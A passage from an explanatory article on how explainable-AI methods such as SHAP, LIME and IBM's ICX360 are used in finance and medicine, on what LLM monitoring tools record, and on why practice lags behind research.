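The mix of models in finance appears to have changed since then. In a fourth survey, published in October 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems at 196 firms, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Even if the increase is real, it doesn't mean that firms have stopped using SHAP. A bank that kept its ten credit and fraud models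 and added 13 chatbots would now have mostly generative systems, but could still use SHAP to explain the ten older models.

Published medical studies also rely heavily on SHAP. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 journal articles from 2023 to 2025 and found that SHAP was the most widely used method, followed by Grad-CAM and LIME. In its list of the articles, SHAP or a variant appears in about half, Grad-CAM in about a third and LIME in about a sixth.

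The review's search terms included "SHAP" and "LIME" but not "Grad-CAM", which may exaggerate SHAP's lead over Grad-CAM but cannot explain its lead over LIME. The choice of method depended strongly on the type of data. Studies of health records and genes relied almost entirely on SHAP, for example to explain how a tree ensemble predicted changes in diabetes patients' blood sugar. Studies of medical images mostly used heatmaps. One study gave SHAP values to an LLM, which used them to write personalised health recommendations.

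Eshkiki and colleagues warn that SHAP, as normally used, treats features as independent, although clinical measurements are usually correlated. They also found that only 19 of the 43 articles considered human factors, such as whether users trusted an explanation or could act on it. SHAP's popularity in medicine is therefore weak evidence that it helps doctors.

### From lime to ICX360

Most of these methods are available as free software. The table lists some of the main packages by the year they were released or introduced in a paper.

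| Year | Software | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | lime | fits LIME's local models to predictions from tables, text and images |
| 2017 | shap | calculates SHAP values, with a fast version for tree ensembles and later support for generated text |
| 2019 | AIX360 (IBM) | collects different kinds of explanation for different users |
| 2019 | InterpretML (Microsoft) | trains interpretable models and also explains black boxes |
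| 2019 | Captum (Facebook, now Meta) | calculates attributions for neural networks built with PyTorch |
| 2022 | TransformerLens | lets researchers read and change a transformer's internal values |
| 2023 | Inseq | scores parts of the input for each token of generated text |
| 2023 | Captum's language-model functions | apply LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients to LLMs |
| 2024 | ContextCite | finds the source sentences that influenced a reply |
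| 2025 | ICX360 (IBM) | explains a whole reply by parts of the prompt or by changes to it |
| 2026 | Anthropic's code for the Jacobian lens | lists words that represent a model's internal values |

IBM's two toolkits show what developers had to redesign for generated text. Wei and colleagues kept AIX360's basic division of its code into black-box and white-box explainers. But a credit model already has separate features and a numerical output, while ICX360 needs extra components to turn a prompt and a reply into something similar:

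- Segmenters divide the prompt into words, phrases or sentences.
- Infillers write replacement text for a part that the software removes, using another language model.
- Scalarizers turn the reply into a number.
- Model wrappers let the same explainer work with an LLM on the user's own computer or one on a server.

Dividing access into black-box and white-box was also too coarse for LLMs. Wei and colleagues split black-box access by whether the user sees only the text of a reply or also gets token probabilities. They split white-box methods into those that use gradients and those that use attention weights. ICX360's three methods cover all of these cases except attention.

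One of the toolkit's own examples shows how much depends on the new components. A user asks, "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" and the LLM answers "Airline". CELL, the toolkit's method for finding contrasting prompts, uses an infiller to replace "way to" with "price to", and the answer becomes "$1,099". Finding this change took only ten runs of the LLM. The scalarizer, which in this example checks whether an answer still follows from the original prompt, rated the first answer "neutral" and the second "contradiction". But the price answers a different question rather than contradicting the original one, so the user learns almost nothing about why the LLM recommended flying. A loan officer would need an infiller that changed the facts of her question but kept its subject, and a scalarizer that recognised a real change in the advice.

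Wei and colleagues compare ICX360 with six other tools on five features they chose themselves, such as explaining a full reply and scoring units that make sense to a reader. They report that only ICX360 has all five. The comparison is not entirely consistent, because they mark Captum as unable to explain a full reply but write elsewhere in the paper that it calculates the log-probability of the whole output.

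ICX360 also leaves out mechanistic methods, so a team that wants to know both which input sentence influenced a reply and what the network computed from it needs at least two sets of tools.

### Monitoring products

Companies that run LLMs often buy monitoring software, such as LangChain's LangSmith or Datadog's LLM Observability. This software records what a system did but usually does not test why the model did it, though vendors sometimes present it as a way to make AI transparent.

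For each request, the software stores a trace, a list of the steps the application took. A trace of the reply about two missed payments would include the officer's question, the search of the lending manual, the passages it found, the full prompt and the reply, with the time and cost of each step. Many products also have a second LLM grade the reply, for example on whether it agrees with the passages.

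Suppose the trace shows five passages, two of which mention missed payments. An engineer can tell that the LLM received both, but not which one it relied on or whether it would have given the same reply without either. A low grade from the second LLM doesn't show this, because it measures the quality of the reply.

The trace makes the question easier to answer because it contains the exact prompt, which the engineer can give to a tool like ContextCite. Without a record, she might not be able to reconstruct what the LLM had received, especially if someone had updated the manual since. Monitoring therefore supplies the material for an explanation, but Gartner's forecast of more spending on observability does not cover how many companies will use that material to produce one.

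Firms monitored predictive models in a similar way before they had chatbots. In the 2024 UK survey, 88% of firms using AI tracked accuracy or related measures, and 72% tracked robustness and stability. If a bank sees the accuracy of its credit model fall, SHAP may help it find out whether the model has started to rely on a different feature.

### Why practice differs from research

The gap between the papers and the surveys is one between people who develop methods and people who apply them, and it comes partly from what conferences publish. A researcher can get a paper into NeurIPS by inventing a method, but not by reporting that SHAP worked as expected on hospital records. That result goes to a medical journal, where Eshkiki and colleagues would find it. The gap is not mainly between universities and companies, since most respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues were academics,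 and Dhaini and colleagues found that academics and industry specialists preferred the same methods.

The older methods are probably popular because of the kind of model people have to explain. In the 2024 UK survey, gradient boosting, which produces tree ensembles, accounted for 32% of all uses of AI, and transformers for only 10%. SHAP has a fast version for tree ensembles, but sparse autoencoders can't be used on these models because they have no layers of internal values. In medicine, SHAP was also most dominant for tabular data.

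But tables cannot be the whole reason people still use SHAP and LIME, because the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed worked with text and used them too. Their models mostly returned a label, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", with a probability. Having a number as output matters more than the form of the input. LIME and SHAP can explain a model that returns a number without a scalarizer, so people who use such a model have little reason to look for newer methods.

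Convenience also affects which methods people choose. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the 34 people why they had chosen a method, 18 said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said that it was popular, and only ten mentioned rigorous research and testing. A widely used package can become more popular because it attracts more tutorials and colleagues who know it. Dhaini's interviewees complained that developers had stopped maintaining some packages and that many tools handled only classification. Inseq and Captum could explain generated text by the end of those interviews, so some people may not have known about the newer tools or may have found them too slow.

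Only four of the 34 said they had trouble finding ready-made software. Software could still be a major obstacle, because the researchers asked about a method people had used. Someone who gave up on sparse autoencoders and went back to SHAP would have described the project with SHAP.

Lack of access to model weights is a serious obstacle to mechanistic methods for some companies. A bank that uses a supplier's LLM without access to its weights cannot apply these methods to it. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses in 2024 and 39% of systems by 2026. Lack of access is a weaker explanation for academics, who can download models with public weights. Most of the 34 respondents worked in universities, but only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability.

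Many of them probably had no use for it. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a patient a high risk score needs a reason that concerns the patient, and a circuit diagram does not provide one without much more work. Moshkovitz and colleagues recognise this difference. They mainly criticise methods whose inventors claim they will help people, and do not object to research on a model's internals that aims only to understand deep learning.

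### Does the field need fewer new methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work because researchers have invented methods before deciding what they should achieve. They want researchers to define a specific goal, make a claim that an experiment could disprove, test faithfulness, name a real use, and try the explanation on the people it is meant for. Counterfactual explanations are their main example of a clear goal, because it is easy to check whether a program has found a small change that reverses the decision.

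Deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that engineers could see deep learning improve because they could count its mistakes on agreed tests. Explainable AI has no such test. A new attribution method can beat an older one on one measure of faithfulness and lose on another.

This reply is convincing about measurement, but better definitions would not remove the other causes of the gap. A bank would still have tree ensembles to explain and might still lack access to its supplier's LLM. Most of the 34 respondents also said that explanations had helped them. They may have been too optimistic, but a developer who finds a leaked feature with SHAP has benefited, whether or not researchers agree on what an explanation is.

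The most practical proposal is to check whether automatic scores predict how much an explanation helps with a particular task. For the bank's chatbot, researchers could give loan officers replies with known errors and highlight the passages that different attribution methods selected. The bank could use a faithfulness test to choose its software only if officers caught more errors with the methods that scored best on that test.
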